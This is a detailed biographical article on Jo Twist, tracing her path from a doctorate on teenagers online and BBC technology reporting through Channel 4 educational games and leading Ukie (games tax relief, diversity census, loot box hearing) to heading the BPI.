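# Jo Twist: her career from BBC technology journalism to Ukie and the BPI

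## Who is Jo Twist, and what posts and honours has she held?

Dr Jo Twist OBE has been chief executive of the BPI, the trade body for UK recorded music, since 17 July 2023. Its members are the three major record companies (Sony Music, Universal Music and Warner Music) and hundreds of independent labels. Journalists report her views on AI and music because she speaks for those companies. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or music after training on large numbers of existing works, and developers might want to use the labels' recordings. On the day Twist started, Music Week's *Dr Jo Twist takes charge at the BPI* listed protecting artists and rights-holders from AI as a high priority, along with the opportunities AI might bring them.

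Twist worked in video games before moving to music. She led Ukie, the Association for UK Interactive Entertainment, from 2012 to 2023. Before that she was a technology journalist, a think-tank researcher and a commissioner of digital projects for the BBC and Channel 4. She has a doctorate on online communities.

Ukie and the BPI are both trade bodies, which companies in an industry fund to represent them to government, the press and the public. When Ukie (2023) announced Twist's departure, it described work that included running business support programmes, meeting politicians, speaking to the media for the sector, and running education schemes to bring new people into the industry. Ukie is a not-for-profit and by then represented over 600 businesses, including developers, publishers, platforms and service providers. The BPI represents more than 500 label businesses, according to the Mayor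 of London's *Mayor's Cultural Leadership Board*. Twist also oversees the BRIT Awards, the Mercury Prize and the Official Charts Company, which the BPI co-owns, according to SXSW London's speaker biography, *Jo Twist*.

The chief executive of a trade body is an employee. Ukie's board hired Twist after months of research and interviews, and when she moved to music, the BPI's chair, YolanDa Brown, welcomed her on behalf of the BPI, "its Council and members". A chief executive tells ministers and reporters what the members want, and could not for long argue in public against the companies that fund the body. When a newspaper quotes Twist on copyright, it is therefore quoting the record companies' position as well as hers. She may well believe what she says, but official statements are poor evidence of whether she does.

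### Posts since 2000

| Dates | Employer | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | BBC Newsround | Researcher |
| 2003–2005 | BBC News Online | Technology reporter |
| 2005–2006 | Institute for Public Policy Research | Senior research fellow and head of digital society research |
| About 2006–2009 | BBC | Multiplatform research manager; multiplatform channel editor, BBC Three |
| 2009–2010 | BBC | Multiplatform commissioner, Entertainment and Switch |
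| 2010–2012 | Channel 4 | Commissioning editor, education |
| 9 January 2012–summer 2023 | Ukie | Chief executive |
| 17 July 2023–today | BPI | Chief executive |

Broadcasters used "multiplatform" to describe content on websites, phones and games as well as television. Switch was the BBC's brand for teenagers. A commissioning editor chooses and funds work that outside producers make.

Twist started as chief executive of Ukie on 9 January 2012 and of the BPI on 17 July 2023. For the Ukie start date, *Meet the new UKIE CEO*, in the games trade magazine MCV, quoted Ukie's note on the appointment and gave the day and month, while *Dr Jo Twist appointed as new CEO of UKIE*, on GamesIndustry.biz, gave the year. Ukie announced on 28 February 2023 that she would leave that summer, but did not name a last day. The BPI confirmed that she "officially starts in the role today, Monday 17 July", and Cooke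 (2023), in *Jo Twist formally joins BPI as new CEO*, reported it the same day.

Some accounts wrongly date these moves to 2014 and 2024. The 2024 date may come from confusion about her successor. Two of her senior colleagues ran Ukie after she left, and Nick Poole was not due to become chief executive until 1 April 2024, as GamesIndustry.biz reported in *UKIE names Nick Poole as its next CEO*.

Her earlier dates are softer. They rest mostly on an interview that Twist gave in November 2018 to Archives of IT, a charity that collects the histories of people in British computing, and on The Org's *Dr Jo Twist Obe*, a page on a website of staff profiles and a weaker source. The two differ in small ways:

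- Archives of IT has her joining Newsround as a researcher, while The Org calls her a broadcast journalist there. She may have been one and then the other.
- Archives of IT gives her three years at BBC News Online from 2003, yet also has her leaving journalism in 2005.
- Archives of IT calls her Channel 4 post "Commissioning Director for Education". MCV, GamesIndustry.biz and The Org all have "commissioning editor", which is the title in the table.
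- The BPI dates her doctorate to 2001, while The Org ends her studies in 2000. Both can be true, since universities often award a doctorate some months after the student has finished.

### Honours and awards

Most short biographies of Twist come from her employers or the organisers of events where she speaks, who reuse one another's wording, so an award listed in all of them may have only one source. The BPI published the same biography with both of its 2023 announcements, and whole phrases from it appear in later biographies from City Hall and SXSW London.

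Her state honour is better documented. Twist became an Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE) in the Queen's Birthday Honours of 2016. The London Gazette's *Birthday Honours List* (2016), the official record, lists "Dr. Joanna TWIST, Chief Executive Officer, Ukie" among the OBEs in an entry dated 11 June, with the citation "For services to the Creative Industries".

The reason for the honour is a little less clear. MCV, in *Jo Twist made OBE and Debbie Bestwick awarded MBE*, treated it as games industry news and singled out the strong relationship with government that Twist's team had built at Ukie. Twist told Archives of IT that, because the citation named the creative industries, the OBE was "recognising a lot of the stuff that I'd done way before Ukie", including risky digital projects from before Channel 4. The official wording is consistent with her interpretation, since it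 does not mention games, but it identifies her by her Ukie post, and a six-word citation cannot show how much the earlier work counted.

She does not seem to have received another state honour since her OBE. City Hall and SXSW London both still list her as OBE, which would have changed to CBE if she had been promoted to the next rank.

In May 2016, a month before her OBE, Twist won the Outstanding Contribution prize at MCV's Women in Games awards. In 2019 she was named MCV Industry Hero and also Devcom Hero, an award from a game developers' conference for leadership in the European games industry. Both 2019 awards appear in a biography at The Org, but the BPI left them out in 2023, so they are less well supported than the rest. The London newspaper the Evening Standard also included her in its 2019 Progress 1000, a list of influential people. Computer Weekly, an IT trade magazine, added her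 to its Hall of Fame in 2021. Her most recent honour is a place on the music magazine Billboard's UK power list, which SXSW London mentions without giving a year.

Ravensbourne University in London made her an honorary visiting professor in 2018, according to The Org. In 2023 the BPI called her a visiting fellow there. The more recent biographies do not mention Ravensbourne, but they still list her as a visiting lecturer at Goldsmiths, another London university.

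### Boards, charities and advisory seats

Twist has also done much work outside her main jobs, and several of these roles are easily mistaken for honours when listed. The best documented is at BAFTA, the British Academy of Film and Television Arts, the charity that runs Britain's best-known film, television and games awards. She chaired its Games Committee from July 2018 to 2022 and was a BAFTA trustee over the same years. When she became chair, BAFTA was adding games members in the UK and North America and promoting games as a culturally important craft. She had also sat on its taskforce on sexual harassment and bullying in film, games and television.

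BAFTA (2018) announced Twist as the new chair of its Games Committee on 25 July 2018, to succeed Nick Button-Brown, who had served for two years. City Hall and SXSW London both wrongly date her time as chair from 2013. BAFTA described her in 2018 as a long-standing member of the committee, so 2013 may be the year she joined it.

Several of Twist's roles concern disability. She is a vice president of SpecialEffect, a charity that helps disabled people play video games. A charity's vice president normally lends it their name and contacts, without a trustee's legal responsibility. By 2018 she was also the government's Sector Champion for Disabilities, a role in which a senior figure presses their own industry to serve disabled people better. In the 2018 interview, she argued that studios should plan for accessibility from the start of a game's design and modify controllers where players need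 it. She has probably given up the government role, since neither the BPI in 2023 nor the later biographies list it. She is also the patron of Safe in Our World, a mental health charity with roots in the games industry.

Sources differ on whether Twist is still a trustee of Historic Royal Palaces. This independent charity manages unoccupied royal palaces, including the Tower of London and Hampton Court, according to Diversity UK's *Sue Wilkinson OBE reappointed as a Trustee of Historic Royal Palaces*. Its board has a chair and up to eleven trustees, all unpaid, who must ensure it uses its money and resources well, according to Historic Royal Palaces. Twist was one of the trustees whom the King appoints. The Mayor of London lists her trusteeship as current, while SXSW London puts it in the past. If both were accurate when they appeared, the SXSW London text is the later one and she has left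 the board.

She is still a trustee of two smaller charities, the Wiggin Foundation and the BRIT Trust. The BRIT Trust is the music industry's charity and supports music education, so that role is closely related to her BPI job.

Twist's seat on the Mayor of London's Cultural Leadership Board is the easiest of her advisory posts to confirm, because the Mayor's office publishes the members' names. The board meets four times a year and advises the Mayor on culture and the creative industries. Twist first joined as head of Ukie, according to an earlier membership list in the Mayor of London's *Cultural Leadership Board*. That term ended in 2024, and she later returned as head of the BPI. The Mayor of London's *Mayor's New Cultural Leadership Board announced* (2025) lists her as one of 20 members for 2025 to 2028.

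SXSW London also lists her as a member of the honours committee of the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which considers nominations for honours like her own. She also sits on the board of the Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre, or Creative PEC. The centre conducts and commissions research on the creative industries and prepares briefings for policymakers, according to Newcastle University's *Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre (Creative PEC)*.

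Other seats appear to have been tied to her games job. In 2023 the BPI listed her on the Creative Industries Council, the Creative UK Council and a creative industries advisory group at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, and said she represented games on such bodies. The Creative Industries Council is a forum where industry and government discuss matters such as finance, skills, exports and intellectual property. It took on a new membership in 2025, and the government's *Creative Industries Council* lists Nick Poole for Ukie and Tom Kiehl for UK Music, but not Twist. She was also deputy chair of the British Screen Advisory Council, an independent body funded by the audiovisual industry. GamesIndustry.biz reported in *UKIE CEO joins British Screen Advisory Council board* that she had been a member since 2012. Her recent biographies do not mention the council.

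City Hall and SXSW London both list Twist as a member of the AI Strategic Advisory Team at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research across the UK, but UKRI's own lists do not confirm this. The list UKRI updated on 25 June 2026 shows nine advisory teams for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which is part of UKRI. None is an AI team, and Twist is not a member of any of them.

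The AI team may sit elsewhere in UKRI. A UKRI recruitment notice, *Science, engineering and technology board and strategic advisory teams vacancies*, described a new advisory body on AI and robotics that would draw members from existing panels and open recruitment. It would cover subjects from basic mathematics and computer science to the responsible use of AI and AI policy. This is probably the team in her biographies, although UKRI did not use that name in the notice.

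If the council's usual rules apply there, her role is quite different from her day job. Under UKRI's *Terms of reference for strategic advisory teams*, a team has at most 15 members, who work up to ten days a year for a fee. They advise the council's staff, who make the decisions. Members "should not act as representatives of their own organisation, research area or sector". They must also declare any commercial interest that might affect their advice, and may have to withdraw from related discussions. For the head of the BPI, the use of copyright recordings to train AI would be an obvious case.

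## What did she do before she led a trade body?

Twist did not have to speak for an industry in any job she held before 2012, so what she wrote and said in those jobs is better evidence of her own opinions than her later official statements are.

### A thesis on teenagers online

Twist first used the internet in 1992, as a geography student in Edinburgh. She wrote her undergraduate dissertation on the city's internet cafés, comparing them as places for debate with the coffee houses of nineteenth-century Paris. She told Archives of IT that many of her lecturers doubted people could form meaningful communities online, but one encouraged her to continue. She went on to a doctorate at the University of Newcastle's Centre for Urban Technology.

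In her doctoral thesis, *Identities On the Line*, Twist (2001) asked how people connect their online communities with the places where they live. She thought researchers had mostly studied one or the other, and that work on "virtual communities" had too little fieldwork and was too American. Meanwhile, politicians and companies assumed that internet access would help revive poor neighbourhoods. BT and the publicly funded Economic and Social Research Council supported her through a joint award. BT's research laboratories wanted to know whether internet access could strengthen local communities.

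Her case study was Newham Young People Online, a group of about 40 people aged 11 to 25 in one of London's poorest and most ethnically diverse boroughs. A youth worker recruited many of them through his courses on making web pages. Twist used ethnography, in which a researcher observes a group and often takes part in its activities. She followed the group's mailing list, which carried four or five messages a day and was busiest after school. She also interviewed members alone and together, studied their home pages and helped them make a publicity video.

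The thesis partly argues against Robins and Webster, two academic critics of internet culture who saw "virtual culture" as a retreat from the conflict and disorder of real places. Twist replied that the boundary between virtual and real was "melting" and that treating them as opposites hid what people were doing. New members of the Newham group usually introduced themselves by naming their school or neighbourhood. The group designed a website for a local youth festival, and three members interviewed the director of a new arts centre in Stratford.

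Going online did not spare them conflict either. One 14-year-old had made a web page attacking the "in crowd" at school, and a stranger left insults about it on the group's message board. She answered with insults, then rewrote the page, which Twist judged equally confrontational. This is good evidence against the claim that life online is free of trouble, though any single quarrel would refute a claim that strong.

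Members differed in what they gained. A 15-year-old whom Twist calls Riz said it was easier at school to be friends with someone of the same colour, but ethnicity was not an issue in the group, where everyone was busy learning something. He preferred talking online because it gave him time to think. A 17-year-old refugee from Somalia preferred to meet members in person first so that she could talk to them comfortably online. She too said the group had made her more confident.

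Twist said her key finding was about how members learned. They looked things up for themselves, shared what they found and gave helpful criticism of one another's web pages. She compared them to *otaku*, a Japanese word for obsessive fans, and thought they were learning in a way that schools rarely allowed. She argued that government schemes focused too narrowly on job skills, and that people also needed room to play, chat and make things, or they would have little reason to come back.

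The fieldwork shows that the internet was useful to these teenagers, but not how many others would benefit, because this group had chosen to join and had a committed youth worker. Much of the evidence for their new skills and confidence also comes from what they told Twist. She acknowledged some of these limits, calling the group "just one messy model".

### Newsround and BBC News Online

The BBC hired Twist in 2000 because of this research. Newsround, its news programme for children, wanted to build a "virtual community". She applied to be an associate producer, expecting to be turned down, and the programme made her a researcher on £18,500 a year. She was one of three "e-angels", who produced online material to accompany an eight-minute television bulletin. She had to learn HTML, write stories, make graphics and run live web chats. She also devised a game, Poacher Patrol, about a decade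 before she commissioned games for Channel 4.

Newsround's website was still growing when Twist arrived. *Newsround online* (November 2001), a notice in the teachers' magazine Tes, welcomed the programme's first full online service, where children could read about anthrax, the Northern Ireland peace process or Harry Potter. Twist later told Archives of IT that all journalists should work at Newsround to learn how to explain complicated matters simply.

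In 2003 she moved to BBC News Online as a technology reporter. She wrote a lot about citizen journalism, in which members of the public publish their own reports and pictures. The London bombings of July 2005 made the subject urgent, because people caught up in the attacks recorded them on their phones. On 10 August that year the BBC published her article "Citizens do media for themselves", on self-publishing and Creative Commons, a set of free licences that authors can use to let others copy and reuse their work without giving up the copyright.

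While she was a BBC reporter, Twist gave an interview to the writer J.D. Lasica, and the blog Creativity Machine published notes on it. She said that publishing tools had become easy to use, but that people still needed a strong reason to make something. Sharing photographs on Flickr had led her to blogging. According to the blog, she described online community as a mixture of connectivity, relationships and difference, nearly the same headings she had used to analyse the Newham group.

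The blogger was disturbed by how "weightless and effortless" such accounts made amateur creativity sound. The objection is fair, and Twist had partly anticipated it in her thesis, where she wrote about who had access to computers, who taught the teenagers to use them and how little say the teenagers had in their own neighbourhoods. Less of this seems to have come through in the interview.

She kept writing for the BBC after she left its staff. In the blog post *2005*, her friend Metcalfe (2006) named her as the author of a BBC News article on 2005 as the year of the "digital citizen". Another blog, Belitang Computer's *2005 was of digital citizen* (2006), summarised what is almost certainly the same article, without naming her. The summarised article described how bystanders had filmed the Asian tsunami, the London bombings and Hurricane Katrina, often before the professional media did. One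 of its examples was a Boston city councillor who made video blogs for his voters about murals, graffiti and repairs. It also quoted the journalist Dan Gillmor, who wanted large news organisations and the public to contribute to the news together.

### What was her part in ippr's copyright report?

By then Twist was at the Institute for Public Policy Research (ippr), a centre-left think tank, where she led research on digital society for just over a year. During that time ippr was running a project on intellectual property (legal rights such as copyright and patents), which led to a report that looks awkward given her present job.

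In *Public Innovation*, Davies and Withers (2006) argued that policy should treat knowledge as a public resource first and a private asset second. They recognised that companies may have no reason to invest in new ideas if they can't stop rivals from copying them, but that people also need to share ideas to learn, find new artists and start businesses.

Davies and Withers wanted the government to resist calls to strengthen existing rights, though they did not propose weakening them. They also wanted it to invest more in the public domain, meaning material that anyone may use. They criticised digital rights management, the software companies use to restrict copying, because it caused trouble for disabled people, researchers and archivists. They also recommended making it legal for people to copy their own CDs onto an iPod. The Bill Blog's *ippr IP report* (2006), by a member of the project's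 steering group, picked out this recommendation as "press-friendly". Record companies, which were then fighting online piracy, would probably have disliked much of this.

Twist did not write the report or sit on its steering group, but Davies and Withers thanked her and one other colleague for helping during the project. In an earlier paper for the same project, Withers thanked her and five others for "comments, help and advice". As head of digital society research, she may have had more influence than these acknowledgements suggest. But think tank colleagues often comment on one another's drafts, including ones they disagree with, so the report does not show that Twist changed her mind when she later defended the record labels' copyrights.

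### BBC Three and Switch

Twist returned to the BBC in about 2006. She worked first for BBC Three, its television channel for young adults, and then for the BBC's entertainment department and its teenage brand, Switch. Her job was to find multiplatform projects, which broadcasters agreed they should make, though they were much less sure what viewers wanted.

One fashionable answer was the alternate reality game, in which the makers tell a story through websites, emails, phone calls and sometimes live events, all made to look real. Players investigate together as if the story were happening. At the South by Southwest festival in Texas in 2009, Twist told a panel that this was perhaps not "the way to go forward yet" and that BBC audiences were not ready, according to Goss (2009), in *BBC*, for the technology site TechRadar. She called her suggestion "slightly controversial".

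Her reason was that watching a programme from start to finish still mattered to much of the audience. She preferred to build on something viewers already did. She thought producers could make a social game out of the way people watching together, or talking about a programme by phone or instant message, like to be "cleverer or funnier" than the person on screen. Goss reported no audience figures to support her, so this was a commissioner's judgement about a mass audience. She also challenged the production companies, which she said had left a "creative gap" by not working out how to make anything but linear programmes.

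Twist told Archives of IT that she left the BBC for Channel 4 in 2010 because she was frustrated at not being able to commission games.

### How did Channel 4 commission its games?

Channel 4 has to provide educational content as part of its public service duties. It used to show programmes for 14- to 19-year-olds between 9.30 and midday on weekdays, when most people that age were busy, according to MCV's *Alice Taylor discusses C4's Develop Award-winning indie game commissions*. Taylor, the commissioning editor for education since 2007, moved the spending online.

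The department set themes, and independent studios pitched games to suit them. Channel 4 paid the studios it chose and offered their games for free. About half of a £4.5 million fund went to independent British companies, for projects of up to £800,000 each, according to MCV's *Channel 4 ramps up game funding*. In 2010 the department received another £1 million for projects aimed at 10- to 14-year-olds, MCV's *C4 signs Bozek's Inensu* reported. Twist said that Channel 4 did not ask her team to show a financial return, "just an impact on young peoples' lives". This gave the team unusual freedom, although such an impact is much harder to measure than sales.

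MacDonald interviewed the two commissioning editors together for the games site Rock Paper Shotgun in *Channel 4's Alice Taylor, Jo Twist*. Taylor called the approach "soft learning", meaning that teenagers would play the games in their own time, outside the classroom. Twist had recommended something close to this in her thesis nine years earlier.

### Which of the games were hers?

Twist joined in May 2010 and took over the interactive work when Taylor left to start a company, as GamesIndustry.biz's *Alice Taylor to leave Channel 4* reported. Because a game can take a year or more to make, several projects began under Taylor and finished under Twist.

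| Project | Studio | Credit for commissioning |
|---|---|---|
| Bow Street Runner (2008) | Littleloud | Taylor |
| Privates | Zombie Cow | Taylor |
| The Curfew | Littleloud | Almost certainly Taylor |
| The End | Preloaded | Announced under Taylor; Twist took over |
| Sweatshop (2011) | Littleloud | Announced under Taylor; Twist took over |
| Battlefront II, Nom Nation, International Racing Squirrels | Various | Twist, according to Archives of IT |

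The Curfew, an adventure game about civil liberties, was one of Channel 4's earlier titles by the time PC Invasion described the ten games planned for 2011. MCV's *Channel 4 Education details newest game projects* lists Littleloud among the studios with games due in summer 2010. If The Curfew was one of those games, Channel 4 must have ordered it before Twist arrived.

It is harder to say who commissioned Sweatshop. Archives of IT credits Twist, but the game was one of the ten Channel 4 announced for 2011, and MCV's *Raft of UK studios signed up by C4 Education* named Taylor as the editor leading that work at the time. Twist was already a commissioning editor alongside Taylor and may well have helped to choose it. The fairest account is that Channel 4 signed the game under Taylor and released it under Twist.

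Battlefront II, which won a Digital Emmy, has nothing to do with the Star Wars game of the same name.

### What did the games ask players to do?

The End was a platform game about death in which teenagers solved puzzles and answered questions about their beliefs. Sweatshop made the player the floor manager of a clothing factory in a developing country. It borrowed its rules from tower defence, a type of game in which players place defenders along a path to stop waves of attackers. In Sweatshop the path was a conveyor belt, and the player placed workers beside it to make hats, shirts, bags and shoes as orders arrived (Ferrari, 2011, *The Frightening, Real-World Strength of Channel 4's 'Sweatshop' Game*). The workers included children as well as skilled adults.

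A shouting boss demanded more clothes, faster and for less money. Players could spend money on a fire officer or squeeze in more workers and risk a deadly blaze, according to Actipedia, a collection of activist projects. They could train their staff, or sack people who had lost a limb at work. Between levels, the game presented facts about the conditions in which real clothes are made. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Gaming Guilt* described the player's own wish to succeed as the most dangerous enemy, because the habit of playing to win led people to mistreat the workers.

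This is close to Twist's account of why games teach. "Games are learning, they are empathy engines," she told Archives of IT in 2018. She argued that players can practise life safely, see what follows from a decision, then go back and choose differently. She thought this builds resilience and critical thinking. Sweatshop fits the part about decisions well because players' choices cause the human harm behind cheap clothes, while viewers of a documentary only learn about it.

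Players may not apply the lesson when they shop for real clothes. Ferrari called Sweatshop one of the most compelling and effective political games of recent years, but he was an adult critic already interested in political games. To test Twist's claim, someone would have to compare what teenagers knew and bought before and after playing, ideally against a group that had only read the same facts.

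## What did she do as head of the games trade body?

Twist took over an organisation that had recently changed its purpose. Founded in 1989 as ELSPA, it had represented games publishers, the companies that finance and sell games. In 2010 it became Ukie and opened its membership to developers, who make the games, and to educators and technology firms. The board wanted a chief executive to suit the wider membership, according to MCV's *Twist to become UKIE CEO*.

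She had never run a trade body or a games company, and later told Archives of IT that she thought she had been "quite a risky candidate". But she had spent nearly two years at Channel 4 buying games from the kind of small independent studio Ukie wanted to recruit. GamesIndustry.biz reported that Ukie's chairman, Andy Payne, said her experience of media and commissioning would help games makers get "further political and economic traction".

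Twist admitted in MCV's interview *Jo Twist, UKIE* that many small companies thought a trade body had nothing to offer them. Developers could also join TIGA, a rival body that had turned down a merger with Ukie in 2011. Ukie had just over 100 members when she arrived and over 600 when she left. She had some luck with timing, because app stores were making it much easier to start a studio.

In her first weeks, Twist set out her approach to lobbying in *UKIE's Jo Twist* on GamesIndustry.biz. She believed ministers would change a policy if someone gave them evidence, good stories and a reason to act, though she conceded that this might sound "Utopian". She said the industry needed more "rockstars" to take to government to tell those stories, and called Ian Livingstone, one of the best-known figures in British games, a "poster boy". Evidence was harder to find because nobody had a full count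 of the games people bought as downloads. She told MCV that without such data "we cannot lobby government effectively".

### Tax relief for games

Ukie wanted the government to cut the cost of making games in Britain, as Canada already did for its studios. The government announced a tax relief in the March 2012 Budget, about ten weeks after Twist started.

The relief was worth 25% of up to 80% of a game's production budget, according to PocketGamer.biz's *UKIE*. If a studio spent £1 million on designing, producing and testing a game, all of it eligible, it could count £800,000 towards the relief. A loss-making studio could claim 25% of that, or £200,000, in cash, while a profitable one could instead deduct a further £800,000 from its taxable income.

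Britain was then in the European Union, so it needed the European Commission's permission to subsidise an industry. The relief should have begun in April 2013, but that month the Commission opened an investigation. It doubted that a fast-growing market needed help and feared that member states would compete to offer the biggest subsidy. It set out the arguments in its *Commission Decision of 27 March 2014 on the State aid scheme SA.36139* (2014).

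EU rules allowed aid that promoted culture, so the two sides argued mostly about culture. Ukie said developers had to please players in North America and Asia, which discouraged them from making games that felt British or European. Investors were therefore less willing to pay for such games. TIGA listed games that studios would have made with a tax break, but some of its other figures weakened the case. Independent British developers made 54% of their turnover from British sales, which suggested British buyers already liked British games.

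As concessions, the government dropped a rule that tied the relief to goods and services used in the UK, and it limited how much subcontracted work a studio could claim for. It also showed that its cultural test was selective, since only 19 of the 74 British-made games released in the UK in 2012 would have passed. The test awarded up to 31 points, 20 of them for a game's content and cultural contribution. The Commission approved the relief on 27 March 2014, and the government expected it to cost about £35 million a year.

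TIGA had a good claim to the credit. On the day the relief was approved, it announced victory in a "relentless seven-year campaign" (*Budget 2014*, 2014), which had begun while Twist was still at the BBC. Ukie had also lobbied for the relief before she arrived. In a 2022 MCV interview, *Ukie and the decade ahead*, Twist praised the "tremendous work" that others had already done, but also said Ukie had played "a major part".

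Twist's own part came after the Budget, when the government consulted on how the relief should work. She met TIGA's chief executive, Richard Wilson, before Ukie began gathering views, and later went through Ukie's draft with him point by point. Ukie also invited companies outside its membership to its regional seminars, and she told PocketGamer.biz that 85 of them came. This outreach probably made it harder for officials to exploit differences between the two trade bodies. But the Commission had raised specific legal objections, which the government answered by changing the scheme and supplying the figures.

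### Computing in schools

Twist had even less to do with the decision to teach computer science in English schools. Livingstone led the campaign for it, called Next Gen Skills, and Ukie's members paid for it. By the time Twist gave her first interviews, the Department for Education had already accepted the recommendations of a skills review he co-wrote. Computing replaced information and communication technology in England's national curriculum in September 2014. Twist told MCV in 2022 that these were "early successes that I can't take credit for".

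She put more of her own effort into helping teachers cope with the change. Few of them had studied computer science, and computer science graduates could earn more in industry. Twist wanted Ukie to provide lesson materials and ask teachers what they needed. She also thought schools should teach the principles of computing, because any particular programming language would soon go out of date.

Ukie's main work in education became Digital Schoolhouse, a programme that helps teachers teach computing creatively. By 2022 it was working with the Arts Council to turn eight libraries into learning hubs. Twist was proud of the programme, but in 2018 she told Archives of IT that too few girls were choosing computer science and that schools still struggled to teach it creatively.

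### Staff and data after the Brexit vote

Immigration was among Ukie's lobbying issues by 2013, according to Twist's column *UKIE's Jo Twist on raising the profile of UK game development*. The 2016 vote to leave the EU made the issue much more urgent. Ukie wanted studios to remain able to hire from abroad. It also wanted personal data to keep moving freely between Britain and the EU, since online games depend on a constant connection with players in other countries. In November 2018, less than five months before Britain was due to leave, Twist warned that without a legal basis for these transfers things would be "quite difficult".

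In June 2021 the EU decided that British data protection was good enough for data transfers to continue. Ukie had lobbied for this alongside the rest of the technology and creative industries, and banks, airlines and many others needed it too, so Ukie's contribution was probably small.

They did less well on staff. EU citizens lost the automatic right to come and work in Britain at the end of 2020, which has made it harder for games companies to attract them, according to ICAEW, the chartered accountants' professional body. The share of games workers from the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area was still 20% in 2021 but 16% in Ukie's most recent survey. Ukie's current chief executive, Nick Poole, partly blames the cost of visas. He also thinks some people found work at home as the industry grew elsewhere in Europe, as Spencer (2026) reported in *Only 38 per cent of game developers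 recommend the UK* for the games magazine Edge.

### The games map

One of Twist's first projects at Ukie was to find out where games companies were based. She had trained as a geographer, and told Archives of IT, "I suppose that was a little bit of my geography coming out in me." In her 2013 column she said Ukie was trying to learn why games companies cluster in certain towns, whether for cheap rents, fast broadband or like-minded people. Ukie then made an online map with Nesta, an innovation charity. The version she cited in 2018 showed 2,277 games companies, 102 universities and 151 service companies.

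The map was useful for lobbying because MPs could see the games companies in their own constituencies. It could also make the industry look bigger than it was. Wilson told MPs in 2019 that about 66% of the UK games businesses TIGA had analysed had four staff or fewer, so many of the dots on the map probably represented companies with only a few people.

### Who works in games?

Twist knew much less about the people in those companies. In 2019 the latest figures MPs had were from 2015, when women made up 19% of the workforce and ethnic minorities 4%. Twist thought the survey behind them was too small and unrepresentative to be much use. Clive Efford, a Labour MP, told her that four years without new figures "does not sound like there is a great deal going on".

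Ukie responded with a census, which the University of Sheffield ran and analysed independently with support from the Arts and Humanities Research Council. According to Mark Taylor's *UK Games Industry Census 2020* (2020), the survey opened in September 2019 and ran for six weeks. Anyone in the industry could answer, but people who volunteer for a survey about diversity may not be typical, so the researchers also recruited through a representative sample of games organisations. They got 3,208 responses, equal to about 20% of the workforce.

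The census was really a survey. It had too many respondents from London and large companies, and too few from the smallest companies. Taylor found that adjusting for this made little difference. Freelancers were probably under-represented as well.

| Share of games workers | 2019 | 2021 | UK comparison in the 2020 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28% | 30% | About 47% of people in work |
| Sexuality other than heterosexual | 21% | 24% | 3–7% of adults |
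| Anxiety, depression or both | 31% | 38% | 17% |
| Nationals of other EU or EEA countries | 19% | 20% | About 7% of working-age people |

Two-thirds of the workforce in 2019 were 35 or under. Workers also came from fairly privileged families, with 62% having grown up in a household where the main earner had a managerial or professional job. That was a higher share than in any other creative industry except publishing.

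Some results looked better or worse depending on the comparison group. About 10% of games workers were from ethnic minorities. Ukie correctly reported in *UK games industry announces results of diversity census and launches #RaiseTheGame pledge* (2020) that this was slightly higher than the share among all people in work. But Taylor had also found that it was lower than the share among people of working age and the 14% in IT and software, the industry most like games. Black people made up 2% of games workers and 3.4% of the working-age population.

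The finding on long hours is the least convincing. Fewer than 4% of respondents said they usually worked more than 50 hours a week, although the industry is notorious for "crunch", the long days before a deadline. Taylor pointed out that earlier research had found more overwork, and that some respondents may have reported their contracted hours rather than the hours they actually worked.

In her introduction to the report, Twist drew attention to the shortage of women, the high rates of anxiety and depression, and the lack of ethnic minority staff in senior jobs.

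### Did the diversity pledge work?

Ukie launched a pledge, #RaiseTheGame, on the day it published the census. Companies that signed it promised to recruit more widely, make their workplaces more welcoming and put more diverse characters in their games. The founding partners were EA, Facebook, Jagex, King and Xbox. Ukie aimed to sign up 200 companies, covering half the workforce, by 2021.

By March 2022 it had 205 partners, according to Ukie (2022), which did not say what share of the workforce they employed. The second census, from autumn 2021, had over 3,600 responses and showed what Ukie called "marginal improvements". The share of women rose by two percentage points, which is small enough to come from a change in who answered. (Ukie also reported that 5% of workers were Black and 2% Asian. It had almost certainly swapped the two figures, since it said that little had changed.)

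Even a real rise would not show that the pledge had worked, because the pandemic had changed how and where people worked. A better test would compare the companies that signed with similar ones that did not. Ukie asked its partners to report each year on how they had done, so it may have some of the information needed.

Ukie had meant to repeat the census every two years, but the next survey did not start until November 2025, long after Twist had left. It drew 1,610 responses, less than half as many as in 2021, according to Craig, in *22% of the UK games industry workforce has been affected*. Over the previous three years, 22% of respondents had been affected by a job loss. The figure was 20% for white British workers, 24% for people from ethnic minorities and white people who were not British, and 30% for trans workers. Taylor suspected that the groups with higher rates more often held the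 junior posts and types of job that companies cut, and did not think employers had singled them out. If he is right, the small number of ethnic minority staff in senior roles, which Ukie's first census had found, would help explain their higher rate.

### The argument over loot boxes

Twist's hardest public appearance as head of Ukie was probably on 26 June 2019, when a House of Commons committee questioned her about addiction and gambling in games. Much of the argument was about loot boxes, which players buy without knowing what is inside. In EA's FIFA games, for instance, players buy packs of footballers to improve their team, so someone who gets a poor pack has a reason to buy another.

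Julian Knight, a Conservative MP, asked whether Twist agreed with EA that loot boxes were just "surprise mechanics" with no ethical implications. She said she could not give "a simple yes or no". She compared them to LOL Surprise dolls, which children unwrap to find out which one they have. She said that few games had loot boxes, that players could ignore them, and that eight gambling regulators around the world had agreed they were not gambling. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, replied that regulators in Belgium and the Netherlands had ruled that FIFA's packs were gambling.

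The comparison with dolls is weaker than it looks, because a toy company does not know how a child plays with a doll and cannot offer the child another one seconds after a disappointment. Collins had made a similar point earlier in the hearing, saying that companies now design games around data on how people play.

Knight then cited the researcher David Zendle, who had found a link between spending on loot boxes and problem gambling. Twist answered that the link was only with problem gamblers, and that other people's spending was unaffected. She had a point, since the link does not show that loot boxes cause gambling problems, and people who already have a problem may buy more of them. But Knight did not need to prove causation. If problem gamblers spend the most, companies are making money from people who struggle to stop, even if everyone else can stop.

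Collins asked whether the industry should set its own limits on how much risk a loot box could carry. Twist said Ukie would take guidance from the gambling regulators. Efford said this was inconsistent, because the industry relied on regulators when they agreed with it but rejected the World Health Organization's decision to recognise "gaming disorder" as a condition. Twist had said earlier that afternoon that many scientists thought the decision was premature, and that the industry wanted more and better research. Collins pointed out that researchers needed data which the companies held and would not share.

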